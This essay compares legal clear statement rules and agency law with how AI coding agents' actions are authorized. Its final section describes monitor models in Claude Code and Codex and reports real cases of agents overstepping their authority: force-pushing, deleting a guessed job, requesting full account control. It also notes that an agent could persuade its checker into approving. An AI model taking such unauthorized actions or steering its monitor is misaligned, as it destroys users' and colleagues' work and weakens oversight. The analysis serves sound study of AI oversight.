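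Gluck and Bressman conclude that their survey findings are a problem for most defences of clear statement rules, because those defences depend on Congress learning what courts require. Manning (2015) replied that the findings were illuminating but did not change the reasons for doubting that Congress has a single intention for judges to find. That is a fair answer for judges who ask how a reasonable reader would understand a statute, but it doesn't help those who justify a presumption by saying that it teaches Congress to write more clearly.

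### The clarity tax

John Manning had already raised a different objection in *Clear Statement Rules and the Constitution* (2010). He argued that these rules impose a "clarity tax" on Congress, which must write with exceptional clarity whenever a bill touches a value that judges have singled out. In his view, the Constitution contains many specific bargains about who may do what, some of which favour federal power, and doesn't protect federalism or the separation of powers in the abstract. A judge who extracts a general value of federalism from those bargains and enforces it may upset the balance they struck.

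This objection works well against *Gregory*. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce and makes valid federal law supreme over state law. A judge cannot work out from a general commitment to federalism how certain she must be before applying an age discrimination law to state judges. The objection is somewhat weaker in *Learning Resources*, the tariff case, where Roberts could point to a specific clause giving Congress the power to tax. But that clause doesn't specify how clearly Congress must write when it delegates the power, so a judge still has to find the required level of clarity elsewhere. Barrett said in the same case that the Court had not yet adopted the major questions doctrine as a rule demanding more clarity than ordinary interpretation requires, and that she was sceptical of adding new rules of that kind. Gorsuch replied that the Court already applies many such rules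 to protect values no weightier than the one behind the major questions doctrine.

A common defence of clear statement rules is that they burden Congress little if they are stable and well known. Once Congress knows that it must mention the states, adding a sentence takes almost no effort. The survey partly supports this defence, because 81% of the staff said they would draft differently if courts applied the canons more consistently. But it also suggests that courts had not met those conditions. The rule on state immunity had been changing for decades, and hardly anyone in the sample could name it.

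Even when the rule is stable, the extra sentence may be politically difficult to add. In the survey, 99% of the staff said that the need for consensus produces ambiguity in statutes. A city council might have the votes for "manage and improve" but lose three members if the ordinance said "sell". Defenders of the presumption would say that a council that wouldn't vote for sales shouldn't be able to authorize them by accident. But the same council might also have lacked the votes to forbid sales. In that case the members left the question open, and a judge who demands a clear statement decides it for them.

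## When someone acting for another needs express authority

Judges had rules for people who act on someone else's behalf long before Congress created federal agencies. When a homeowner hires someone to sell her house, she is the principal, who gives the authority, and the person she hires is the agent, who acts under it. Justices Gorsuch and Barrett both use these private-law rules to explain the major questions doctrine, but they disagree about what the rules show.

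### Express and implied authority

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) is a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and law professors. Under its main test, an agent has authority to do something if she reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that he wants her to do it. The principal gives express authority when he states it in specific words. Implied authority covers whatever is necessary or usual for the job, and anything else a reasonable agent would think the principal wants in the circumstances.

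Suppose a restaurant owner goes abroad for a month and tells her manager to "look after the place". The manager can order fish and hire a waiter, because restaurants need both. If the freezer breaks, he can probably buy another. He can't sell the building, even if he gets a very good offer.

This test depends on an act's consequences, not on particular words. According to the Restatement's commentary, an agent with some discretion should still hesitate before committing a crime, giving away the principal's property, or taking an incidental step with major legal effects, such as pledging that property as security for a loan. Owners who want to mortgage their restaurants usually say so, so this owner's silence is evidence that she doesn't want to. Other evidence can outweigh her silence. If she spent her last week at home visiting lenders with the manager and left the loan papers on his desk,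 he might reasonably believe she wanted him to go ahead.

### Reading a power of attorney

A power of attorney is a document setting out an agent's authority, often over much of the principal's property. Judges have traditionally read these documents more strictly than the restaurant example suggests. Gorsuch collects several such cases in his concurrence in the Supreme Court's tariff decision, *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026). In *Attwood v. Munnings* (1827), a principal had authorized his agent to act "generally for him and in his name" and to do whatever was advisable in his affairs. When the agent accepted certain debts on his behalf, the English court held that the agent had no authority to do so because the document contained "no express power" to accept them.

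The general words in *Attwood* literally covered what the agent did, much as "any recipient of Federal assistance" covered California in *Atascadero*. The court may have read them narrowly to protect principals from agents who could ruin them. Or it may simply have read the document as its author would have expected. Lawyers usually write a power of attorney as a list of particular powers followed by general words, and experienced readers take the general words as helping the agent carry out the particular ones.

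Borrowing was a recurring source of disputes. In *Hawtayne v. Bourne* (1841), the manager of a mine borrowed money on the owner's credit to deal with an emergency. The court held that the power to manage a mine did not include the power to borrow for it, even in cases of necessity. The law reporter ICLR's entry for a later case, *Bryant, Powis, and Bryant Ltd v La Banque Du Peuple*, summarizes the rule as "Power to Borrow must be express".

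In *Reckitt v Barnett Pembroke and Slater Ltd* (1929), the House of Lords applied the strict approach to a less sympathetic agent, who had used cheques on his principal's account to pay his own debts. Most of the judges in the court below thought a letter from the principal to the bank allowed him to do this. The House of Lords disagreed, reasoning that a power of attorney exists mainly so that the agent can manage the principal's affairs, and that he can't give away the principal's property without a clear power to do so.

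*Reckitt* would probably be decided the same way under the Restatement, since hardly anyone appoints an agent to pay the agent's own debts. *Hawtayne* is a better example of a protective rule, because the manager needed express authority even though an owner might well want him to borrow a modest sum to save the mine.

### Gifts and house sales

The Uniform Power of Attorney Act (2006), a model law that more than half the states have adopted, lists things an agent can do only if the power of attorney expressly allows them. They include making gifts, creating or changing a trust, changing who will receive the principal's life insurance or retirement money, and delegating the agent's authority to someone else.

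Suppose Ruth signs a document letting her son do everything she could do herself. Under the Act, he can sell her house for a fair price, because general authority over real property includes selling it. But he can't give her niece $500 of her money, even if old letters clearly show that Ruth sent the niece that amount every year, because the document itself has to expressly grant the power to make gifts.

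The son needs more explicit authority for the smaller transaction because Ruth gets the money when he sells the house but gets nothing back when he makes a gift. Changing a beneficiary can also undo her plans for what happens after she dies. People often sign these documents in case they become unable to manage their affairs, so Ruth may be unable to notice or correct a mistake. The Act's standard form has a separate space for the principal's initials beside each of the listed powers, under a warning that these powers could greatly reduce her property or change who inherits it.

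Under the Restatement, the fact that people rarely authorize gifts in general terms is evidence of what Ruth meant, and better evidence can overcome it. Under the Act, her son has no authority to make gifts without express language, even if everyone knows she meant to give it to him. The Act's rule is substantive in Eidelson and Stephenson's sense, and it is close to a super-strong clear statement rule because it demands specific text. But it gives fair notice, because the legislature wrote down the list before Ruth signed anything.

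### A rule for one kind of agreement

In *Kindred Nursing Centers v. Clark* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a state court's rule requiring express authority. Olive Clark and Joe Wellner lived in a Kentucky nursing home. Olive's daughter and Joe's wife, each acting under a power of attorney, had signed agreements to arbitrate disputes with the home. After Olive and Joe died, their families sued the home over the quality of their care.

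Olive's document gave her daughter power over all matters affecting Olive "in any possible way". Kentucky's highest court accepted that this covered arbitration agreements. But the state constitution protects the right to a jury trial, which people give up when they agree to arbitrate, so the court held that an agent could not give up that right unless the document specifically said so.

Justice Kagan, writing for seven of the eight justices who took part, held that the rule violated federal law, which requires states to treat arbitration agreements like other contracts. The Kentucky court had suggested that its rule would also apply when an agent tried to give up the principal's other fundamental rights, for example by binding the principal to an arranged marriage. Kagan was not convinced, because no Kentucky court had ever required explicit authority for other contracts affecting constitutional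 rights. Justice Thomas dissented because he thinks the federal arbitration law does not apply in state courts.

*Kindred* doesn't threaten the Uniform Act's rule on gifts, since Kagan objected to the special treatment of arbitration, not to requiring express authority in general. The Court also treated the two families differently, because the Kentucky court had said that Joe's narrower document did not cover arbitration even on an ordinary reading. Kagan sent that case back so the court could decide whether its special rule had influenced the reading, and later that year the Kentucky court stood by its reading. A document can therefore fail to authorize something on its ordinary meaning, even without a rule requiring express authority. The justices faced the same possibility in the tariff case.

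### The babysitter and the credit card

In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Court held that the Secretary of Education could not cancel student debt en masse under a statute that let him "waive or modify" student aid rules in an emergency. Justice Barrett joined the majority and wrote a concurrence that applied the law of principal and agent to statutes. She argued that the major questions doctrine is part of ordinary statutory interpretation.

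She imagined a grocer who tells a clerk to go to an orchard and buy apples for the shop. If the shop usually keeps 200 apples, the clerk has no authority to buy 1,000, because the grocer would have been more direct about such an unusual order.

In Barrett's better-known example, a parent hires a babysitter for the weekend, hands over a credit card and says "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes the children to an out-of-town amusement park, where they spend two days on rollercoasters and a night in a hotel. Barrett thought the trip might fit the instruction literally but probably did not fit a reasonable understanding of it. The instruction covers ice cream or a film. A parent who wanted to allow such a big trip would normally have said more.

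Barrett thought the parent could authorize the amusement park trip without mentioning the park. Leaving tickets on the counter would be enough. Less obvious clues might also be enough, such as showing the babysitter where the suitcases were or mentioning a $2,000 budget for entertainment. Barrett also thought the answer might differ if the babysitter had taken the children on such trips before or was their grandparent.

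Gorsuch replied in the tariff case that children do have fun on rollercoasters, so the words alone can't explain why the trip seems wrong. He thinks it seems wrong because people already accept a rule that someone with delegated authority needs clear permission to do anything extraordinary. If one parent leaves the children with the other parent and gives the same instruction, the trip might be fine. He also doubted that the answer would be obvious in a community where adults raise children collectively, such as a kibbutz.

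These variations fit Barrett's explanation about as well as they fit his. A parent on a kibbutz who says "make sure the kids have fun" may mean something different, and be understood differently, because everyone there has different expectations. A social norm about babysitters is also hard to separate from the context in which people talk to them.

The two approaches give different results when the clues favour the trip but don't make permission clear. Suppose the parent pointed out the suitcases, and the babysitter is 60% sure that an overnight trip would be welcome. Under Barrett's approach, she could go if the most natural reading of the instruction allows the trip, but under Gorsuch's she would need clearer permission.

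### Asking people about the babysitter

Barrett's example depends on what ordinary people would think, but she offered no evidence about that. Tobia, Walters and Slocum, in *Major Questions, Common Sense?* (2023), put her example to 500 people in the United States, recruited online. They analysed the answers of the 475 who passed simple attention checks.

All participants read about a parent who hired a babysitter from Saturday morning to Sunday night and said, "Use this credit card to make sure the kids have fun this weekend." Each participant then read one of five randomly assigned endings, so roughly 95 people saw each. The children had fun in every version. The researchers asked whether the babysitter had followed or violated the instruction, and how reasonable the babysitter's response was on a scale from 1 to 7.

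| What the babysitter did | Share who said this violated the instruction | Average reasonableness |
|---|---|---|
| Bought the children pizza and ice cream and rented a film to watch together | 0% | 6.84 |
| Played cards with them and never used the credit card | 49% | 5.83 |
| Took them to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel | 8% | 4.68 |
| Rented a film that only the babysitter watched | 85% | 3.32 |
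| Hired an entertainer who brought a live alligator to the house | 10% | 3.12 |

Ninety-two percent of respondents thought the amusement park trip followed the instruction. On average, respondents rated it less reasonable than pizza and a film, but still above the middle of the scale. Tobia and colleagues conclude that people understand general instructions to allow a wide range of actions, and that judges can't defend the major questions doctrine as a description of ordinary language.

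The results count against Barrett's claim that the limit is common sense, but they don't quite show that people thought the babysitter had authority for the trip. Someone can follow an instruction in a way that the person giving it never agreed to. A taxi driver told to reach the airport by six follows the instruction if he gets there on time by driving on the pavement. Similarly, 90% of respondents said that hiring the alligator followed the instruction, although they rated it the least reasonable of the five choices.

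Under the Restatement, the question would be whether the babysitter reasonably believed that the parent wanted this. The reasonableness scores come closer to measuring that, and they favour the trip less than the 92% figure does. A follow-up survey could ask whether the babysitter was allowed to charge the trip to the card, or whether the parent could fairly demand the money back. It could also use Barrett's exact words, because "use this credit card to make sure" sounds more like an invitation to spend than her version does.

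The 49% who objected to the card games seem to have understood the instruction as requiring the babysitter to spend something. The major questions doctrine deals only with agents who do too much, but the researchers suggest that people may also worry about government agencies that do too little with their powers.

The same article tests another linguistic defence of the doctrine. The law professor Ilan Wurman developed it from Doerfler's argument that clarity depends on the stakes. The researchers told 469 people about Bob, who drives past a crowded bank on a Friday because he knows it will be open on Saturday. In one version little depends on the bank being open on Saturday, while in the other an important cheque will bounce unless he deposits money before Monday.

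When little was at stake, 95% agreed that Bob's claim to know was true, compared with 86% when the cheque was at risk. People then read one of four versions of the bank's policy, some clearer than others, and said whether it was clear about Saturday. The stakes had no detectable effect on their answers.

This counts against the idea that important questions make ordinary readers see words as unclear. It doesn't show that people ignore the stakes when they decide what to do, so courts may still have reason to set a higher threshold for larger powers. The babysitter survey puts in doubt the assumption that people ordinarily expect clearer authorization for broad delegations than for narrow ones. A defender of the doctrine who had argued for that assumption discussed the survey on The Volokh Conspiracy and called the article important.

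### Can a power to "regulate" be a power to tax?

The justices confronted their disagreement about delegated power in *Learning Resources*. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President deal with unusual foreign threats after declaring a national emergency. Among other things, he can "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits. He imposed tariffs of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican imports and 10% on most Chinese imports, then a tariff of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners. Small businesses and twelve states challenged the tariffs.

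The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and the government conceded that the President has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime. He was therefore like an agent who relies entirely on the principal's instructions. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three.

Chief Justice Roberts wrote the main opinion, but only some of it had a majority. Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson joined the parts on the facts, on Congress's power to tax and on the ordinary meaning of the statute. Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part that applied the major questions doctrine and the short final part that repeated the requirement of clear authorization. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) divides the Court into three camps: Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett; Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson; and the three dissenters.

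In the part of his opinion that a majority joined, Roberts observed that the 1977 statute gives the President a long list of powers but doesn't mention tariffs or duties. Many federal laws let officials "regulate" something, but the government could not name one in which this included the power to tax it. For example, the government conceded that the Securities and Exchange Commission can regulate share trading but can't tax it. The statute also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so part of it would be unconstitutional if "regulate" included taxing.

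These are ordinary arguments about meaning, and they are fairly strong. The point about exports is weaker, because a court could read a general power as stopping wherever the Constitution requires. But it adds to the impression that the statute's drafters weren't thinking about taxes.

In the part of his opinion that only three justices supported, Roberts required the President to "point to clear congressional authorization". When Congress has let Presidents set tariffs, he wrote, it has used words like "duty" and imposed limits. One statute caps a temporary surcharge at 15% and 150 days. No earlier President had used the 1977 statute for tariffs in its almost fifty years. Roberts also refused to exempt emergencies or foreign affairs from this requirement. He based it on both the separation of powers and a practical view of what Congress would probably have intended, without choosing between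 Gorsuch's explanation and Barrett's.

### Six opinions about strength

Gorsuch wants the strongest rule. He thinks broad words are not enough to grant an extraordinary power, and that demanding specific language "is just how clear-statement rules work". He denies that this requires magic words, because "tax on imported goods" or "monetary exactions on foreign imports", a phrase he borrowed from the dissent, would have been as good as "tariff".

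He supports this rule with old cases about corporations as well as private agents. In a 1786 English case, Parliament had given a company of knife-makers broad authority to regulate its members. The company made a bylaw allowing its officials to seize badly made goods, and they took a member's forks. Lord Mansfield held that seizing property was an "extraordinary power" that Parliament had to give expressly. In an 1857 Alabama case, a town with power to license liquor sellers charged $1,000 for a licence. The court held that the price amounted to a ban on liquor, which the town's charter did not expressly authorize.

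Barrett accepts that such cases may support a background convention that readers should consider when working out a statute's most natural meaning. But she doesn't think they show that the Supreme Court has adopted a true clear statement rule. She seems right about the private and corporate cases. As Gorsuch says, the judges who decided them did demand express words, but courts can apply a rule to town charters without having to apply it to acts of Congress.

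Barrett also wrote that she and Gorsuch might disagree only about how much clarity makes a reading the most natural one. She understood him to require Congress to address every major power precisely, whereas she would accept "less obvious" clues, though she found none in this case. But she objected that Gorsuch sometimes goes further and uses the doctrine to stop officials from grabbing power, even if the most natural reading supports them.

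Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, saw no need for the doctrine because the President lost under the usual approach. She counted nine verbs and eleven kinds of transaction in the statute, which combine to make 99 powers. None of the other 98 involves raising money, so a power to impose tariffs would be "the odd man out". She also thought that a President who could impose tariffs under this statute would have no reason to obey the limits in the statutes that mention tariffs.

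Gorsuch accused Kagan of applying the doctrine under another name. He wrote that she had read broad grants of power generously in earlier cases but now relied on the novelty and size of the power, which are standard parts of the doctrine. Kagan replied that she had always read statutes in context, with some common sense about how Congress delegates, and that this sometimes favours the government and sometimes doesn't. Both can treat a fact such as fifty years without a tariff under the statute as evidence of what the statute means, but for Gorsuch it also helps to show that the President is claiming the kind of power that needs clear authority.

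Jackson wrote separately to rely on legislative history. The words "regulate" and "importation" came from a 1941 amendment to an older wartime law, so she examined the House and Senate reports on that amendment and on the 1977 statute. The reports described a power to control or freeze foreign property and didn't mention raising revenue. This evidence is useful but not decisive, because the 1977 House report described a power to "regulate or freeze" property, which repeats the disputed word. In *Dellmuth*, by contrast, the Court refused to look at such reports.

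Justice Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. According to Gorsuch, Kavanaugh accepted that the President needed clear authorization for a power this important, but thought the President had it. In 1971 President Nixon imposed a 10% surcharge on many imports. The government later defended the surcharge in court under the older wartime law, which also let the President regulate importation, and an appeals court upheld it in 1975. Two years later Congress used the same words in the new statute. Thomas wrote in his own dissent that their meaning was by then beyond doubt. The majority answered that one limited decision from a specialized court had not settled their meaning.

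Kavanaugh also argued that a President who can ban imports altogether should be able to take the milder step of taxing them. The argument is attractive because an importer would usually prefer a 5% tariff to a ban. But a ban doesn't bring the government any money, and Roberts replied that a tariff is a different kind of power because it raises revenue from domestic importers. The park director's neighbour could similarly argue that a power to close a park for repairs doesn't include a power to charge for entry, even though most visitors would rather pay than be turned away.

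As a fallback, Kavanaugh would have exempted foreign affairs statutes from the doctrine. Gorsuch thought this exception was far too broad because many of Congress's powers affect foreign countries.

| Opinion | What the President needed | Did he have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, in the part Gorsuch and Barrett joined | Clear authorization from Congress | No |
| Gorsuch | A clear statement in specific language | No |
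| Barrett | The most natural reading, which less obvious clues can support | No |
| Kagan | The best reading by ordinary methods | No |
| Jackson | Support in what Congress intended, including committee reports | No |
| Kavanaugh | Clear authorization, unless foreign affairs are exempt | Yes |

The case is a poor test of which standard is right. If the President's reading was less likely than not, as Kagan thought, it failed at every threshold in the table. Most of the justices disagreed about how likely the reading was, not about how sure they had to be. Gorsuch may be the exception. He wrote that tariffs fit the ordinary meaning of "regulate", since they fix rules that control imports, so the demand for a clear statement may have decided his vote. If he had voted the other way, the President would still have lost by five to four.

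### Do most justices think the doctrine is linguistic?

Someone could argue from these opinions that five justices, a majority, now treat the major questions doctrine as a matter of language. Barrett does so openly. Roberts quoted her *Nebraska* concurrence several times and appealed to common sense. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson used much of the same evidence about how Congress usually delegates and called it ordinary interpretation.

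The count wrongly includes Kagan's group, who refused to apply the major questions doctrine and did not adopt a linguistic version of it. Kagan wrote that the Court had used the doctrine in past cases to override the best reading of statutes, which is a criticism of a substantive canon. It is fair to say that five justices think Congress's habits are evidence of what a statute means, but a judge can believe that and reject the doctrine entirely.

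At the other end, Gorsuch treats the doctrine as a rule that protects Congress's constitutional role. By his account, the three dissenters also ground it in the Constitution and agree that it puts a "thumb on the scale". That makes four justices who treat it as substantive, three who reject it and one who treats it as linguistic, while Roberts gives both kinds of reason. Tobia and colleagues noted that no other justice joined Barrett's 2023 concurrence. None joined her concurrence in the tariff case either.

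The Court's earlier decisions are also easier to explain on Gorsuch's account. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), Congress had defined "drug" to include articles, other than food, "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Nicotine seems to fit that definition, but the Court held that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco. Barrett can answer that readers should look at the whole statute and at the many other laws Congress had passed about tobacco. That is a reasonable defence of this decision, but ordinary readers are unlikely to have all of that in mind when they read the word "drug".

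Although only three justices applied the doctrine against the President, six still support some version of it. Earlier majorities had already required clear authorization, and the dissenters in this case accepted that requirement too, at least outside foreign affairs. The six disagree about how clear the authorization must be, and about whether the doctrine serves to find what Congress meant or to guard against officials who claim too much authority.

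Even Gorsuch joined an opinion that accepts a fairly indirect clue. In 1976 the Court held that a power to "adjust the imports" of a product let the President charge importers licence fees. The majority in *Learning Resources* distinguished that decision partly because the neighbouring subsection mentioned duties, which made it "natural" to read the power as including them. The power itself mentioned neither fees nor duties, so the clue was much like amusement park tickets that a babysitter finds on the counter.

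## How explicit an instruction must be for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as running commands or sending messages. Much like the restaurant owner who tells her manager to "look after the place", the user gives a short, general instruction, and someone has to work out whether it amounts to authorization, meaning permission that covers the particular action the agent would take.

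Companies that build AI agents have started to publish rules about how explicit an instruction must be. Some of the most detailed concern auto mode, a setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

### Four steps

Claude Code normally asks the user to approve each command or file change. In auto mode, a second AI model checks the riskier actions instead and blocks some of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files and edit those in the user's project without a check, because the user can review the edits later. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to the second model.

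The checker applies written rules in four steps, which Anthropic sets out in a configuration guide:

1. Hard blocks stop an action whatever the user has asked for. The built-in one covers sending private data outside the systems she trusts.
2. Soft blocks stop other risky actions, such as releasing software to the live system, unless step 3 or 4 lets them through.
3. Listed exceptions let through some actions that a soft block would otherwise stop. One example is installing software that the project's own files already list.
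4. The user's explicit intent overrides any remaining soft block, but only if her message "directly and specifically" describes the exact action.

The soft blocks work like a clear statement rule. They apply only to certain subjects, where general words are not enough to authorize the agent to act. Spelling corrections fall outside those subjects, so a user who wants one doesn't have to be specific.

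The hard blocks are more like the constitutional limit in *Seminole Tribe*, where Congress could not remove Florida's immunity no matter how clearly it wrote the statute. But they limit only the agent. A user who wants to send the data can switch out of auto mode or run the command herself, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) points out.

### "Clean up the repo"

A repo, or repository, holds a project's files and a record of the changes to them. Programmers often work on a branch, a separate line of changes, and then push (upload) it to a copy of the repo they share with colleagues. A force-push replaces the shared version of the branch with the programmer's own. If a colleague has added work in the meantime, that work disappears from the shared branch.

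Suppose a user tells Claude Code to "clean up the repo". The agent combines a messy series of changes on a branch into one and tries to force-push the result. A soft block covers force-pushing and no exception applies, so the checker looks at what the user said. The force-push arguably serves the user's goal, but the user didn't mention replacing anything on the shared copy. Anthropic uses "clean up the repo" as its example of a request that is too general. "Force-push this branch" is enough, because it specifies the action and the branch.

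"Clean up," like "manage and improve" in the parks ordinance, describes a purpose and leaves the means open. Anthropic tells the checker to ask whether the user authorized the action, which is different from whether it relates to her goal. A similar distinction, between following an instruction and having authority, came up in the babysitter survey.

Anthropic doesn't seem to require specific wording. The checker reads its rules as ordinary prose, so "replace the shared copy of this branch with mine" should work as well as "force-push".

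A harder case is a user who writes, "Combine the five changes I've already pushed into one, and update the shared branch to match." Git, the software that manages most repositories, normally rejects an ordinary push that would discard shared history, so the agent can do what she asked only by a force-push or something equivalent. A court that accepted necessary implication would find that she had authorized it. On a strict reading of Anthropic's wording she hasn't, because she described the result and not the action. It would be better to allow it, because she has plainly thought about what will happen to the shared branch, and requiring the name of the command would put users who don't know the jargon at a disadvantage even when they know what they want.

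### "Cancel my job"

In one example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user of a shared group of computers said "cancel my job", meaning a program running there. The agent searched the list of jobs, picked the one with the closest name, and tried to delete it, which auto mode should block.

The user clearly said what to do but not which job to do it to. The agent guessed, and the job it chose might have belonged to someone else. *Cooper* was similar, since the Privacy Act clearly let people sue the government but was unclear about what they could recover. An instruction can expressly state one part of an action and omit another, and a checker that examines only the verb will miss the omission.

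| What the user wrote | What the agent tried to do | Authorized? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clean up the repo" | Force-push a branch | No | The request is general |
| "Force-push this branch" | Force-push that branch | Yes | It names the action and the branch |
| "Clean up old branches" | Delete branches from the shared copy | No | She may have meant only the copies on her own computer |
| "Cancel my job" | Delete the job with the closest name | No | The agent chose the job |

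The checker also has to detect when there is no instruction. Anthropic treats "can we fix this?" as a question, so asking it does not authorize the agent to start fixing.

An ordinary reading of an instruction is sometimes enough to show that an agent has exceeded it, without a clear statement rule. When someone at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing records, Claude tried to grant a role with full control of the whole account. Justice Kagan similarly thought the President's tariffs failed on an ordinary reading of the statute.

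### What the checker can read

The checker reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's messages, partly because the agent could talk the checker into a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had "implicitly approved" something earlier. Anthropic also removes the results of the agent's commands.

Anthropic excludes statements by the agent, whose authority is in question. This resembles the limit on admissible evidence in *Dellmuth*, where Justice Kennedy refused to consider statements by the legislators whose intention he was trying to find. Anthropic's exclusion is easier to defend, because the agent's opinion that it has permission adds little to what the user wrote. *Loper Bright* is a closer legal comparison, because courts no longer defer to an agency's view of what its statute allows after that decision.

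Anthropic also tested the effect of hiding the agent's messages and command results from the checker. The checker was worse at catching overreaching actions when it could read this material. A version that read only the actions missed the fewest, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. In the earlier calculation about committee reports, extra evidence reduced the expected harm, but that calculation assumed a judge who weighs each piece of evidence properly, and a checker that gives some evidence too much weight can do better without it.

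The exclusion has a drawback. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the list of jobs shows that she has only one running. Her words then identify the job exactly. But the checker, unlike the agent, hasn't read the list, so it can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up. A court following *Dellmuth* has the same difficulty with the council's list of surplus ground.

Anthropic has since relaxed the limit a little. It now gives the checker the current state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. This is a sensible compromise because the checker gets the facts without the agent's argument about what they permit.

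OpenAI gives the reviewer for its programming agent, Codex, more evidence. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this separate reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates and the results of its commands, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up, so it could confirm that the user has only one job. The drawback is that it reads anything the agent has written to justify itself. Anthropic's test suggests that this could be a problem, though a different model with different instructions might do better.

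Authorization is particularly hard to trace when one agent passes work to another. The second agent receives the first agent's orders where a user's message would normally be, so everything it does can look fully authorized. Anthropic therefore checks the task at the handoff, when it can still compare the task with what the user wrote. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act deals with this risk more bluntly by requiring express authority before an agent delegates at all.

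### OpenAI's rules

The Codex reviewer's standard is closer to a sliding scale than Anthropic's four steps are. According to Vaughan (2026), *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI*, the reviewer can record risk as low, medium, high or critical, and the user's authorization as unknown, low, medium or high. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the reviewer can approve low-risk actions automatically, and high-risk ones if the user's authorization is sufficient. Lord Camden's idea that a power should be "clear in proportion as the power is exorbitant" describes this approach better than it describes the Supreme Court's recent decisions.

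If the reviewer blocks an action the user wanted, the user can approve it, but the approval covers only that exact action and a single retry. OpenAI says the reviewer can still refuse if the policy does not let users override that kind of block.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models in general should behave, tells a model in its October 2025 version never to pursue goals in ways that are not "directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions". This is very close to Lord Hoffmann's "express language or necessary implication". In OpenAI's example, a user is having trouble with a peer. The model can suggest what to write to the peer, but it must not send a message on its own initiative.

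The same document tells models to consider context and unstated preferences, and to assume that users want roughly what a reasonable person would. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects. The strict and looser tests are compatible if the strict one applies to goals and the looser one to details, but the boundary between them isn't always obvious. If a user asks for a trip to London, choosing the flight is a detail, but buying travel insurance could be either a detail of a well-planned trip or a purchase she never asked for.

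For longer tasks, OpenAI wants the model to agree on boundaries with the user before acting. In one example, a user asks the model to plan a business trip to London and book everything. Before booking, the model lists what it intends to do, including a total budget of $4,000, and asks whether this is right. Once the user agrees, the model must stay within those limits, even if exceeding them seems to be in the user's interest. Some activities, such as hacking or creating further agents, always need explicit authorization.

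OpenAI also ranks its own rules by what it takes to override them. No one in a conversation can override the strongest. A user can override others only by saying so explicitly. A hint is enough to override the weakest, which OpenAI calls guidelines. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. OpenAI labels each rule with its strength, which American courts don't do for their presumptions.

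Even an explicit instruction may not be enough for the model to act without checking. In another example, a user asks the model to unsubscribe her from newsletters she doesn't read and delete old promotional emails from the last six months. OpenAI wants the model to show her the list of newsletters first and to suggest archiving the emails instead. Her word "delete" clearly authorized deletion, but the model could still be wrong about which emails count as promotional or which newsletters she reads, and either mistake could be hard to undo. Some users will find these checks irritating, but they address the problem of the closest-matching job.

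### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's general document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), says Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new content. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one a user asked about, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them.

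Claude's guidelines generally tell it to find the most plausible interpretation of an instruction, which implies a probability threshold near 0.5 and is close to Justice Barrett's approach to statutes. They depart from this in a few places. Claude should be more cautious about instructions that unlock unusual behaviour than about instructions to be more careful, so doubt favours the more careful behaviour. A short list of hard constraints, such as never helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties, applies regardless of instructions. But these constraints are meant for flagrant cases, where Claude knows or thinks it quite likely that an action falls into a forbidden category. Claude uses ordinary judgment in doubtful cases.

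Claude Code therefore applies two standards to the same instruction. The agent looks for the most plausible reading, as Justice Barrett would, and the checker then requires specific words for risky actions, as Justice Gorsuch would. This division makes sense because the agent would be useless if it required specific words for everything, while a checker that accepted any plausible reading would add little to the agent's judgment.

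### How often the checkers are wrong

Anthropic tested the whole system on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The system wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, or roughly 40. The company also collected 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached, identified because an employee refused the action at the time or someone flagged it afterwards. The checker let through 17% of these, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

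In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker correctly identified the action as dangerous but mistook something the user had said for permission. One user had written "Clean up the PR" (a PR, or pull request, is a set of changes offered for colleagues to review), and the checker treated this as covering a force-push. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier. The checker had trouble judging whether permission was specific enough, although its instructions on that point are strict. Anthropic tried rewording them and found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

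The test also shows the downside of a stricter standard. The checker first makes a quick decision, leaning towards blocking, and then reviews anything it has flagged more carefully. The quick stage alone missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. If one action in a thousand is overreaching, then over 10,000 actions the careful stage prevents about 800 false alarms and lets through about one more overreaching action. It is therefore worth having unless that one action does more harm than 800 false alarms. A false alarm usually does little harm, because the agent tries another way, but deleting a colleague's work could easily do more harm than 800 retries.

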